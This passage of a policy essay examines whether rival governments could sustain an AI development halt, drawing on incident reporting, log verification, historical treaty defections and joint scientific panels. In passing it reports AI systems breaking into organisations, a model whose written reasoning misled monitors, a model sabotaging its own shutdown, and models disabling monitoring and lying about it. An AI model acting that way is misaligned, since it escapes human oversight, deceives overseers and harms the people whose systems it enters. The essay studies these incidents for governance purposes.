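Others expect a "Chernobyl moment" to bring governments together. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for this view. Leaders who ignored a forecast might act after a visible accident, and voters might insist that they do. A public incident could also change what each government believes about the other's view of the danger, because each would know that the other had seen it. In the earlier examples, a state with a *C* of 1 leaves a halt if it thinks its rival is more than about 30% likely to race. If the incident lowered that estimate from 35% to 25%, the halt would hold even though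 the state's own view of the danger had not changed.

The events of 2026 partly support each side. Amodei cited the attack by OpenAI's agents when he called for slower progress. By December, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. The United States and China also agreed to talk. But no government slowed development, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it had attacked more often than earlier models in the institute's simulations, for which the institute had switched off the model's protective filters. Some of the diplomacy might have happened anyway, since Bessent had announced plans to cooperate with China in May, before any of the disclosures.

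None of these incidents did much damage, so they are a poor test of what a disaster would do. They do suggest that a small event can produce talks and better testing without changing the incentive to race.

Tan makes an exception for events that lead governments to change that incentive. One way is to hold developers privately liable for unsafe deployment, so that the cost no longer cancels out. In the first row of the table, a liability of 6 would raise the trigger from 1.25 to 2.75. Tan suggests that developers deposit the money in advance and lose it if they deploy without independent certification. He admits that nobody could deposit enough to cover human extinction, but thinks smaller sums would still help. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the newsletter *Transformer*.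 There is no comparable authority that could fine the United States or China.

### The US-China incident channel

After Xi's visit in September, the White House announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. It also announced a communication channel for incidents. The official text does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it is unclear what the two sides would tell each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

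Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were establishing the direct channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This implies that the channel was not yet working. Trump's announcement of "joint guardrails" after meeting Xi later that month did not settle what either side would have to report.

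A channel between Washington and Beijing could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might think Washington had ordered the attack. A quick call could help correct that, though Beijing would have to believe the caller. Beijing would not learn from the call whether the agent was misaligned or its operators were careless, so the call would do little to bring the two governments' likelihood ratios together.

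The channel would also carry only what a government knew and chose to report. When Anthropic contacted the organisations that its models had entered, the two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. If the company had kept quiet, perhaps no government would have found out. Under a halt, a member that had a similar incident might fear that reporting it would expose a breach of the agreement or prompt demands for stricter rules.

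The two governments could improve the channel by agreeing in advance on what they would have to report. Each could also record beforehand how likely it thought various incidents would be if alignment were very hard and if it were not. A government that had recorded a likelihood ratio of 5 for an incident would find it awkward to announce a ratio of 0.7 after the incident happened, and governments may refuse to record their estimates for that reason.

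### Who would hold the logs?

Aviation offers a model for investigating accidents together. Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the inquiry. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built it can send representatives. Investigators aim to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Participating countries can comment on the draft report and have any comments the lead country rejects attached to the final version.

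Even this system does not always produce agreement. In 1999 an EgyptAir flight from New York crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 217 people on board. Egypt asked the American accident investigators to lead the inquiry. They attributed the crash to the relief first officer's actions, while Egyptian officials, who had the same flight recorder data, argued for a mechanical failure.

An AI incident would be harder to investigate than an air crash. An aircraft's recorders survive the crash as physical objects that investigators can open together, but the developer or tester holds the logs of an AI incident and could delete or edit them. To guard against this, developers could give every member of a halt a cryptographic fingerprint of each log as they create it. Members could use the fingerprint to detect later changes without seeing the log's contents, but it would not expose a developer that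 never submitted a log.

The logs often would not be enough, either. Anthropic corrected its first explanation by running the model again under altered conditions and examining its internal activity, which outsiders can do only with access to the model. A government is unlikely to give a rival such access to its best system, but it might allow a neutral team to do the work on the developer's premises. Anthropic has already agreed to something similar with METR, an independent evaluator. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees about confidential matters. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic must consent to any extension.

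An AI system can also leave a misleading record. Anthropic found that some of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning persuaded them that the model was in a simulation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Two governments with identical logs could therefore disagree about whether to believe what the model wrote.

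Governments might also not believe each other's investigators. Anthropic supports slower development and cites the incidents as one reason for it, so a suspicious official in Beijing could dismiss the company's findings, and might trust British government scientists little more. People are more likely to believe an investigator who admits something embarrassing. AISI's criticism of its own test design makes its criticism of the models more credible, and Anthropic gained nothing obvious by withdrawing an explanation that had flattered its product. Similarly, an American or Chinese inquiry would most persuade the other government if it found that a model from its own country was misaligned, but this would require each government to publish findings that its rival could use against it.

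## Have states left or broken other treaties because they doubted the danger?

Governments disputed each other's evidence of danger, and each other's motives for presenting it, long before AI. States have refused, left or cheated on agreements about whaling, climate change, biological weapons and landmines, and outsiders can now check many of the reasons they gave. Doubt about the danger played a part in the whaling dispute and a smaller one in American climate policy. The states that defected over biological weapons and landmines were mainly afraid of a rival.

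### Why a stated reason proves little

A government has a motive to play down the danger if it wants to leave a treaty, and to exaggerate it if it wants to slow a rival. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such conflicts of interest limit what one party can tell another through "cheap talk", statements that carry no direct penalty even if they are false.

Suppose country A has private evidence of how dangerous AI is, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. Country B wants its restrictions to be exactly as strict as the danger warrants, but A wants them to be 0.1 stricter, perhaps because B is its rival. If B took A's figures at face value, A would add 0.1 to each, so B can't take them at face value. A can credibly tell B only whether the danger is above or below 0.3, and B then sets its restrictions at the middle of that range,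 0.65 or 0.15. If A's evidence points to exactly 0.3, A wants B at 0.4, halfway between the two, so it gains nothing by lying. If A wants restrictions at least 0.25 stricter than B does, B should ignore whatever A says, even when A is telling the truth.

James Fearon applied similar reasoning to war in a 1995 article. War harms both sides, so there is usually some settlement both would prefer to fighting. They may miss it partly because each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to bluff about them. A claim becomes believable when making it requires a sacrifice that a bluffer wouldn't make.

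Whether a defector's doubt is sincere matters because evidence can resolve real doubt but won't stop a state that uses doubt as a pretext. In Aarne and Petrie's formula, a state that values winning at 1.5 times the agreement never defects once evidence persuades it that the risk of catastrophe is 50%. A state that values winning at 10 times the agreement still defects at that risk if its chance of winning is above 20%. If that state claimed to be defecting out of doubt, its partners could give it all the proof it asked for and it would probably still defect. They would do better to reduce what it gains by winning or to detect cheating sooner.

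Three kinds of evidence help to distinguish real doubt about a danger from doubt used as a pretext: whether a government's private papers match its public claims, whether its position changes when the evidence changes, and whether it accepts losses that a government feigning doubt would avoid.

### Whaling

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from 1986, and to review the decision by 1990 based on the best scientific advice. A member that formally objected was not bound by the ban, and Norway, Japan, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024).

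Norway stopped commercial whaling for a few years because of international condemnation, then resumed in 1993. Its government argued that minke whales were plentiful, and Time's *Sharpening the Harpoons* gives an estimate of 86,700 in the northeastern Atlantic. In 1995 the International Whaling Commission's scientists withdrew their 1992 estimate for those waters, which was probably the same figure, and agreed unanimously that they had no valid estimate. The commission called on Norway to halt the hunt immediately, but Norway continued.

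That looks like a pretext, but the hunt was so small that a government that sincerely thought it safe had little reason to change its mind. Norway allowed its whalers 296 minke whales in 1993, about 0.3% of the estimated population. Even if the true population had been half the estimate, they would have taken less than 1% of it. By 2016, Norway's Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries estimated that there were more than 100,000 minkes in Norwegian waters.

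Norwegian ministers also had reasons for whaling that no count of whales could have changed. The foreign minister cited a coastal nation's right to use its resources, and the fisheries minister said that unchecked minke whales would eat too many fish, according to India Environment Portal's *Norway defies international ban on whaling*.

The whalers' opponents did not always follow the evidence either. The IWC's scientific committee had spent years designing a procedure for setting safe quotas, which forbade hunting any stock below 54% of its natural size. The committee backed it unanimously, but the commission declined to adopt it in 1993, and the committee's British chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned. In The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, he said that the commission's reasons "were nothing to do with science, they were political". The newspaper reported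 that the anti-whaling majority wanted to extend the ban indefinitely, however healthy the stocks. The commission endorsed the procedure a year later but has never used it, because members could not agree on how to inspect the hunts.

Iceland had not objected in 1982, so the ban bound it. It left the commission in protest in 1992 (Asmundsson, *Whaling Policy*, 2003). In 2002 it returned with a reservation exempting it from the moratorium, and members accepted it by 19 votes to 18, according to a United Nations document. The reservation ruled out commercial whaling before 2006, or after that while talks on the inspection scheme were making progress (International Whaling Commission, *2002 Special Meeting*). In June 2006 delegates recognised that the talks were deadlocked, and Iceland resumed whaling that year.

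Japan's stated doubts are the hardest to believe. It dropped its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds, according to Statista's *Whaling no end in sight*. It then hunted under an exemption for scientific research, killing 17,637 whales between 1987 and 2019. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice and won in 2014. According to the court's judgment, *Whaling in the Antarctic*, Japan's research plan called for about 850 minke whales a year, but its ships caught about 450 on average. The judgment also quotes the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency, who told a parliamentary committee in 2012 that the programme was necessary "to achieve a stable supply of minke whale meat". He said this in public, but to a domestic audience that wanted a different justification from the one Japan gave abroad.

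Japan's conclusions also stayed the same as the estimates fell. In 2001 New Zealand complained that Japan's Institute of Cetacean Research was still citing a figure of 760,000 Antarctic minkes, which the IWC's scientists no longer accepted (Scoop, *NZ Disputes Japanese Minke Whale Population Claims*). In 2012 the IWC's scientists agreed on 515,000, about a third fewer. The institute welcomed the new number as proof that the stock could support a sizeable harvest (*Whale Research Body Welcomes New Abundance Estimate for Antarctic Minke Whales*). Half a million whales might well support one, but it's hard to tell what estimate would have changed the institute's mind.

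Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2018) justified leaving the commission by saying that some whale stocks were abundant and that members had never properly reviewed the moratorium as they had promised. Japan also ended its Antarctic hunt, although its main example of an abundant stock had been the Antarctic minke whale. A Japanese campaign group, the Iruka & Kujira Action Network (2018), argued that the real reasons for leaving included the cost of the research programme. The industry was receiving about $46 million a year in subsidies while demand for whale meat shrank, according to Mongabay's *Japan resumes commercial whale hunting* (2019). The subsidies show that Japan cared about whaling, but not that it believed its own claims about the stocks. Such spending is evidence of sincere doubt only if the state would lose by being wrong about the danger.

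Iceland may now stop whaling. Its government plans to submit a bill in February 2027 that could ban it, according to AsiaOne's *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026). Campaigners cite public support and animal welfare as well as conservation, and only one whaling company remains. If Iceland does stop, it may be because whaling has become less valuable and less popular, with the dispute over whale numbers still unsettled.

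### The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement

In 1997, negotiators at Kyoto agreed that rich countries would cut their emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels. A US State Department cable lists cuts of 7% for the United States, 8% for the European Union and 6% for Japan. Developing countries took on no such targets. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound only rich countries or would seriously harm the US economy. President Clinton signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate.

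George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001. In the White House's *Text of a Letter from the President* (2001), he wrote that he took climate change very seriously but opposed the protocol because it exempted 80% of the world and would hurt the American economy. He also cited "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge". *Why President Bush Is Right to Abandon the Kyoto Protocol* (Coon, 2001) quotes that passage with approval.

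After the National Academy of Sciences reported on warming that June, Bush accepted that it was real but still rejected the treaty, according to ACHR News' *Bush accepts global warming not Kyoto Protocol*. An internal State Department briefing from the same year gave an official talking points for the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group, including that the president had rejected Kyoto "in part, based on input from you" (quoted in Climate Investigations Center's *U.S. Policymakers Want Input*). The department may have been flattering the group. Still, both sources suggest that Bush would have rejected the treaty over cost and fairness, which he had named openly, even without the scientific doubt.

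The other countries completed the Kyoto Protocol's rules without the United States, which promised not to block them. The protocol took effect in 2005. Canada joined but withdrew in 2011, when its emissions were well above its target.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country set its own target. When President Trump announced the first American exit in 2017, he spoke mostly of lost jobs and of advantages for China and India. The exit took effect in November 2020, President Biden rejoined within months, and Trump ordered a second exit on his first day back in office in January 2025. These reversals followed elections, which changed whose beliefs and interests counted, rather than changes in the scientific evidence.

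Trump's doubt about climate change may be sincere. He has called it a hoax for years, and in 2012 he wrote that the Chinese had created the concept to make American manufacturing uncompetitive, though he later said that was a joke. Many Chinese officials and engineers now suspect a similar motive behind American warnings about AI.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the treaty, then secretly expanded its own weapons programme, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other agents. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least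 66 people, deaths that officials blamed on tainted meat.

Soviet officials publicly agreed that biological weapons were dangerous, but they doubted that the United States had stopped developing them. President Nixon had renounced the weapons in 1969, and his government destroyed its stocks. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, recalls in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues thought the Americans were merely hiding their work better. American intelligence may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, argued in 2000 that it had fed Moscow false reports of a continuing American programme.

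Nixon's decision did not convince Moscow, even though the expense of destroying an arsenal should have made it credible, because Moscow could not see enough of what had happened inside American laboratories. Sceptics in an AI halt could have the same difficulty if a rival closed its largest data centres without letting anyone in to check for others.

In December 1991 Alibek visited former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation. He found no weapons programme, and says this ended his suspicion that the United States had one. By his account, others in the delegation still wanted its report to say that it did. So even if the Soviet programme began out of sincere fear, it may have continued on a pretext. By then it had given many people careers, budgets and status.

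Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, exposed the programme when he fled to Britain in 1989. The US and Britain pressed Moscow to close it but did not resume making biological weapons themselves. President Yeltsin ordered it closed in 1992, though the US government says that Russia still has an offensive programme.

The Soviet case doesn't meet the test for belief-driven defection. Soviet officials could have accepted every Western estimate of what plague or smallpox would do and still built the weapons, because they expected their rival to have them.

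### Landmines

Members of the 1997 Ottawa Convention promised never to use, make or stockpile antipersonnel mines. Russia, China and the United States did not join. Between June and August 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal, which took effect over the following winter. Ukraine, already at war, announced that it was suspending the convention.

None of these governments disputed that mines keep killing and maiming civilians for decades. In March 2025 the Polish and Baltic defence ministers said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. They wanted mines to slow an invading army, and they had watched both sides in Ukraine lay them.

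Their explanation is more credible than most. All five joined between 2003 and 2012, when Russia seemed less threatening, and left after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Finland had destroyed about a million mines to comply, and will have to pay to replace those it needs. But Norway also borders Russia and stayed in, so the new threat did not make leaving unavoidable.

A member could likewise leave an AI halt because it had grown more afraid of a powerful country outside the agreement, even if it feared misalignment as much as before. Better evidence about alignment would do little to keep that member in, because it would need protection from the outside country.

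### Does Beijing want AI arms control in order to cheat?

Some Americans think Chinese proposals for AI governance are a trap. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, write that Beijing wants controls because it intends to break them while American courts make American companies obey, and because it is behind in the best models and chips and would gain from slowing everyone else. Their article comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, and is not US government policy.

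Much of their evidence concerns Chinese conduct. They say that China takes the benefits of trade agreements and avoids the obligations. They think that DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model on the output of Western models against the owners' terms. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, successfully in about four cases, only months after China's premier had proposed a world AI organisation. Dodge and Hochberg also describe Chinese buyers seeking restricted American chips through cloud services, and they cite the Soviet record on arms control. (By their own note, an AI model wrote most of the section that contains the recent examples.)

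These are good reasons to insist on inspections, but they are weak evidence about what Beijing believes. China never agreed to American export controls, so evading them does not break a treaty. A government can spy on a rival's companies and still fear superintelligence, just as the Soviet Union could spy and still fear nuclear war.

Beijing's behaviour in September also fits the theory poorly. A government that wanted a halt so that it could cheat should have welcomed American calls to slow down, but Beijing rejected them. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that Beijing wants only rules it wrote itself, through the organisation it proposed. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because accepting an American offer and refusing one would both count as signs of bad faith.

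They also argue that nobody can verify limits on AI, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign. This is a serious objection to rules about how people use AI, but a weaker one to a halt like MIRI's, in which inspectors would count chips and computation. The chip smuggling they describe is a bigger problem for that plan.

They are somewhat worried about the danger themselves. They cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, or 7 of 100 when researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. They say such systems are developing "a mind of their own". Yet they want the United States to go as fast as possible, and they would probably oppose a halt even if they feared misalignment more, unless they also came to trust China.

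### Is talk of AI safety a way to contain China?

Beijing suspects that Americans raise the alarm about AI to keep China behind, and it can find support for this in official American documents. An executive order of January 2025 makes it American policy to sustain and enhance the country's global AI dominance (Camp and Bachman, 2025, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*). Washington also restricts China's access to advanced chips. When Amodei asked for slower progress, he promised that it would not make the United States lose its lead. Dodge and Hochberg recommend denying AI capability to China and its allies "as broadly as possible", and a reader in Beijing may not care that they also reject safety agreements.

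Other evidence suggests that the US government did not adopt safety as a ploy against China. In February 2025 its vice president told a summit in Paris that he was not there to talk about AI safety, and the president has called the worst danger a hoax. A government using safety as a ploy would be unlikely to say either. Some American warnings have also cost Americans money. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled, supposedly because researchers had got past their safeguards, and the company withdrew them from public release. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August. These decisions suggest real concern about some dangers, though the Commerce Department acted through export controls, the instrument Beijing trusts least.

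A warning can also be both sincere and convenient. An American who is terrified of misaligned AI may still want the United States to build advanced AI first, for the reasons behind the saviour premium, and may support chip controls both out of fear and to keep the country ahead. Chinese officials who correctly detect the second motive would be wrong to infer that the fear is fake.

The two governments' existing agreements provide little evidence about either suspicion because they have required so few concessions. Camp and Bachman call the results of the first official talks, held in Geneva in 2024, modest. The most significant step was a joint commitment that November not to let AI control nuclear weapons. Neither government was known to want AI to have that control, so even an insincere government could agree without giving anything up.

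Offers that are politically painful to make would be better evidence of a government's sincerity. Washington could offer to relax its chip controls if China accepted monitoring, which would make little sense if the real purpose of the controls were to contain China. Beijing could let foreign inspectors into its largest data centres before the United States had signed anything, which it would be unlikely to do if it planned to cheat. A government that dismissed the danger could promise to compensate other countries for any harm its AI systems did. If it were sure the systems were safe, it would expect to pay almost nothing. None of these offers would be conclusive, since a rich government may spend a great deal to keep up a deception.

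### Surviving a defector

Most of these treaties survived when states defied them. Whalers killed nearly 70,000 whales a year in the 1960s. Japan, Norway and Iceland killed just over 44,000 in total between 1986 and August 2024, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024). The International Whaling Commission has no power to enforce its ban, according to Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026), but almost every other country has kept to it. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports that supporters of a path back to commercial whaling withdrew their resolution in October 2026.

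Defection from these treaties did limited damage because the damage grew with the number of defectors and with what each one did. Norway's whaling adds only its own catch to the number of whales killed. American emissions outside Kyoto made warming worse, but cuts elsewhere still helped. Polish minefields don't oblige Portugal to lay any. An AI halt is different because if one state built a misaligned superintelligence, the restraint of all the others might do no good.

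The biological weapons treaty is the closest case to an AI halt, since a smallpox strain escaping from a Soviet laboratory could have killed people in every country. The treaty survived about 17 years of secret violation, partly because of luck in what leaked and where. The United States also saw little military use for biological weapons and had nuclear weapons to rely on, so it felt no need to match the Soviet programme when it found out. A government that discovered a secret superintelligence project would be much less likely to respond so calmly.

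States also had less to gain from defying these treaties than they would from defying an AI halt. Japan had to subsidize its whaling, while many governments expect advanced AI to bring great wealth and military power. If states would defy a treaty to keep whaling, they may be more willing to defy one to keep developing AI. However, most governments never thought whaling or landmines threatened their own survival, and a government that thought AI did would have a stronger reason to comply with a halt than it had to comply with any of these treaties.

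The whaling convention also made room for states that doubted the danger. Norway's objection and Iceland's reservation let them hunt whales as members, though they still had to report their catches. The arrangement annoyed almost everyone, but it kept two of the three whaling nations in the convention. An AI halt could make concessions on inspections or smaller models, but it couldn't exempt a doubting state from its central rule, because that would permit the project the halt was meant to prevent.

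## Can a joint scientific body bring governments' judgements together?

A government that sincerely doubts the danger of AI might change its mind if experts it trusted disagreed with it. Scholefield and colleagues include scientific consensus-building among the processes that would support an AI treaty. The usual way to build consensus is through a joint scientific body, a standing panel of experts from several countries that issues shared assessments. Such panels have assessed the ozone layer, acid rain and the climate for decades, and two now assess AI.

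### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people cannot "agree to disagree" if they meet three conditions. They must start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either receives private evidence, and revise it by Bayes' rule. Their current estimates must also be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Their estimates must then be equal, even if they have seen different evidence and never share it.

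Suppose the United States and China both start with a 20% estimate that alignment is very hard. Each privately runs a separate test, and both know that such a test comes out badly 60% of the time if alignment is very hard and 20% of the time if it isn't. The American test comes out badly and the Chinese one doesn't, so the American estimate rises to 43% and the Chinese estimate falls to 11%. If they announce these numbers, each can work out the other's result, and both move to 27% without handing over any data.

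Real governments don't meet these conditions. If China had started at 5%, it would end at 7% after learning both results, while the United States would still end at 27%. They would disagree even though they had the same evidence and were honest with each other. Governments also seldom know how reliable a rival's tests are, and they have reason to doubt its announcements. If China thought the United States would announce 43% whatever its test had shown, it would learn nothing from the announcement and stay at 11%. A government also isn't a single mind that follows Bayes' rule, since its ministries may hold different estimates.

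The members of a joint scientific body can examine the same tests and settle how reliable they are, and when the body publishes a report, each government knows that the others have it too. But the body can't give governments the same prior beliefs about AI risk, so it should help most when they disagree because they have seen different evidence.

### Expert communities

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas offered a less demanding account of how experts bring states together. He described "epistemic communities", networks of professionals who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence and a policy goal. Leaders facing an unfamiliar problem turn to these experts for advice. Some then get jobs in ministries, and governments in different countries start to define the problem in the same way.

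Haas's main example was the plan that coastal states adopted in 1975 to clean up the Mediterranean. Algeria at first saw it as a threat to industrial growth, but came to support it after marine scientists gained influence in the government. Emanuel Adler gave a similar account of nuclear arms control. American strategists developed the idea from the late 1950s and passed it to Soviet colleagues, partly at unofficial meetings, before the two governments limited missile defences in 1972.

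Critics doubt that the experts' knowledge has so much influence. Karen Litfin, who studied the ozone negotiations, argued that scientists had not given diplomats a settled answer, and that much depended on who framed the uncertain findings and how. James Sebenius pointed out that governments still have to bargain over who pays, even when they accept the experts' view. A government can also promote experts who already agree with it, in which case their influence results from its policy.

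AI researchers as a whole don't fit Haas's definition of an epistemic community, because they disagree about cause and effect. Those who fear misaligned superintelligence may form one, but so may those who think the fear is misplaced, and a government can choose which group to consult.

### Ozone, acid rain and climate

Governments gave the three older bodies different degrees of independence.

| Body | Who chose the experts | Did governments approve the text? | What happened afterwards |
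|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone assessment panels | Co-chairs appointed by the treaty's members | No | Members phased out about 99% of the controlled chemicals |
| European air pollution programme | Governments, which named national experts and research centres | Not line by line, but their delegates supervised the work | Members of a 1985 protocol cut sulphur by over half by 1993, against a target of 30% |
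| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | A bureau elected by governments, mostly from their nominees | Yes, they approve each summary line by line | Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by over 60% after 1990 |

The ozone panels seem to be the best evidence that joint science can bring governments' judgements together, but industry had its own reasons to cooperate. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that destroy ozone, indicated that it could produce substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The next year, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of CFCs. An international assessment had given negotiators a common set of figures, but scientists had not yet established what caused the ozone hole over Antarctica.

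Events in March 1988 help to separate the influence of the evidence from that of substitutes. On 4 March DuPont's chairman told American senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. On 15 March a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were largely responsible for the Antarctic hole. On 24 March DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. The outlook for substitutes had hardly changed in those three weeks, so the new evidence probably determined the timing. But the company seems unlikely to have given up the business with no substitute in sight.

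After 1987 a separate technology panel, which included engineers from the affected industries, found that many users could replace CFCs sooner than they had expected. Governments replaced the planned halving with a complete phase-out. Shared monitoring later exposed a breach. In 2018 scientists reported unexplained emissions of one banned CFC, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

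Under the 1979 convention on long-range air pollution, countries on both sides of the Cold War measured pollution by agreed methods. Modelling centres in Oslo and Moscow calculated how much of each country's sulphur fell on the others. Britain, the largest emitter in western Europe, refused to join the 1985 protocol and doubted that its power stations were killing fish in Scandinavia. Its coal and electricity industries paid £5 million for a joint study by the British, Norwegian and Swedish scientific academies. In 1986, while the study was still under way, the British government accepted much of the case against its power stations and agreed to fit cleaning equipment at some of them. The doubters could hardly dismiss the study as Norwegian propaganda, because they had paid for it and British scientists had helped to run it.

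The effect on emissions is less clear. Much of Britain's later reduction came from replacing coal with gas, and Marc Levy found that several members of the 1985 protocol had been planning similar cuts anyway. Governments can also converge on a belief that is partly wrong. West Germany changed sides in 1982 after reports that its own forests were dying, but the damage turned out to be less extensive than people had feared.

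The IPCC shows that agreement about the science can achieve little when acting on it is expensive. In 1995 governments approved a cautious sentence about a "discernible human influence" on the climate, and by 2021 they called that influence unequivocal. Yet emissions grew for most of that period. The United States left the Paris Agreement twice, and in January 2026 it announced that it would leave the IPCC too.

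The approval procedure doesn't explain these results, because members of the air pollution programme cut emissions even though it was closely tied to governments. Cost explains more, since Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta found in 1994 that states' positions on ozone and acid rain largely followed how badly the pollution hurt them and how much it would cost to reduce.

The AI equivalent of a CFC substitute would be a system that provides most of the benefits without the danger. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) finds that AI built for particular tasks already brings measurable gains in science, health and agriculture and is easier to govern in high-stakes fields. A panel that showed governments how much they could gain from such systems might do more to support a halt than another warning would. It would not persuade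 a government that wanted superintelligence for military power.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 commissioned an international assessment of advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel, which gives only technical feedback. The writers control the text and make no policy recommendations.

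China is on the panel for both editions of the International AI Safety Report. The United States took part in the first, published in January 2025, and commented on drafts of the second but declined to back the final version. Its reasons are unclear. It was leaving several international bodies at the time, so its refusal is only weak evidence that it objected to the findings.

The first edition found broad agreement that AI could not yet escape human control. In a passage quoted in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), it reported that experts disagreed about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others considered it a modest risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that loss of control could end in human extinction but would not necessarily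 be catastrophic, noting that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

A year later the evidence was stronger. In laboratory experiments, models had disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. They could also distinguish tests from real use more often. "We can't be in total denial about those risks," Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). But experts were still divided, and the second edition describes a risk whose likelihood is uncertain and whose severity could be extreme.

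Formal dissent has been rare. In the interim edition of May 2024, Ireland's representative objected that its language might suggest humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. The writers have mostly dealt with disagreement by describing it in the text.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed 40 members the following February. According to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026), 117 countries, including China and Russia, voted in favour, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel still has two American members, as many as China has, because members serve as individuals.

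The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its tone is more worried than that of Bengio's other report, partly because of what it leaves out. It warns that the risk of losing control grows significantly as people give AI systems more freedom to act, and that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous ones. This passage gives no probability and doesn't mention that experts disagree, although the panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement. Members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement with the findings ("unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous"), and no member attached a dissent.

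The mandate also excludes military AI, so the panel can inform governments about the danger of building superintelligence but not about the military advantage of building it first. That advantage may matter just as much to their decision.

Governments disagreed about how closely they should be involved in the panel. Developing countries wanted more say in nominating experts and some administrative role, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The richer countries largely prevailed. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argues that the panel has yet to explain how it secures its independence. Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, said that recommending policies would "pollute" its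 ability to provide evidence (Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference*, 2026). Because Bengio leads both bodies, a sceptical government could reasonably ask how far the second body's findings confirm the first's.

### Safety institutes and unofficial dialogues

The network of national AI safety institutes has the opposite gap. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, launched it in 2024 without China. They renamed it in December 2025, dropping the word "safety". Its institutes have tested models together and compared methods, but the network does not issue a common estimate of the danger. This makes it more useful for agreeing on how reliable a test is than on how serious the danger is.

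Americans and Chinese meet in unofficial dialogues, including one on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since October 2019. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan proposes common safety guidelines for models, shared information about attackers and emergency hotlines. Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant, broadly agrees but would rather have narrow, step-by-step cooperation that leaves room for development than broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities. These essays are about criminals and terrorists misusing AI, the issue on which the two governments were already closest to agreement.

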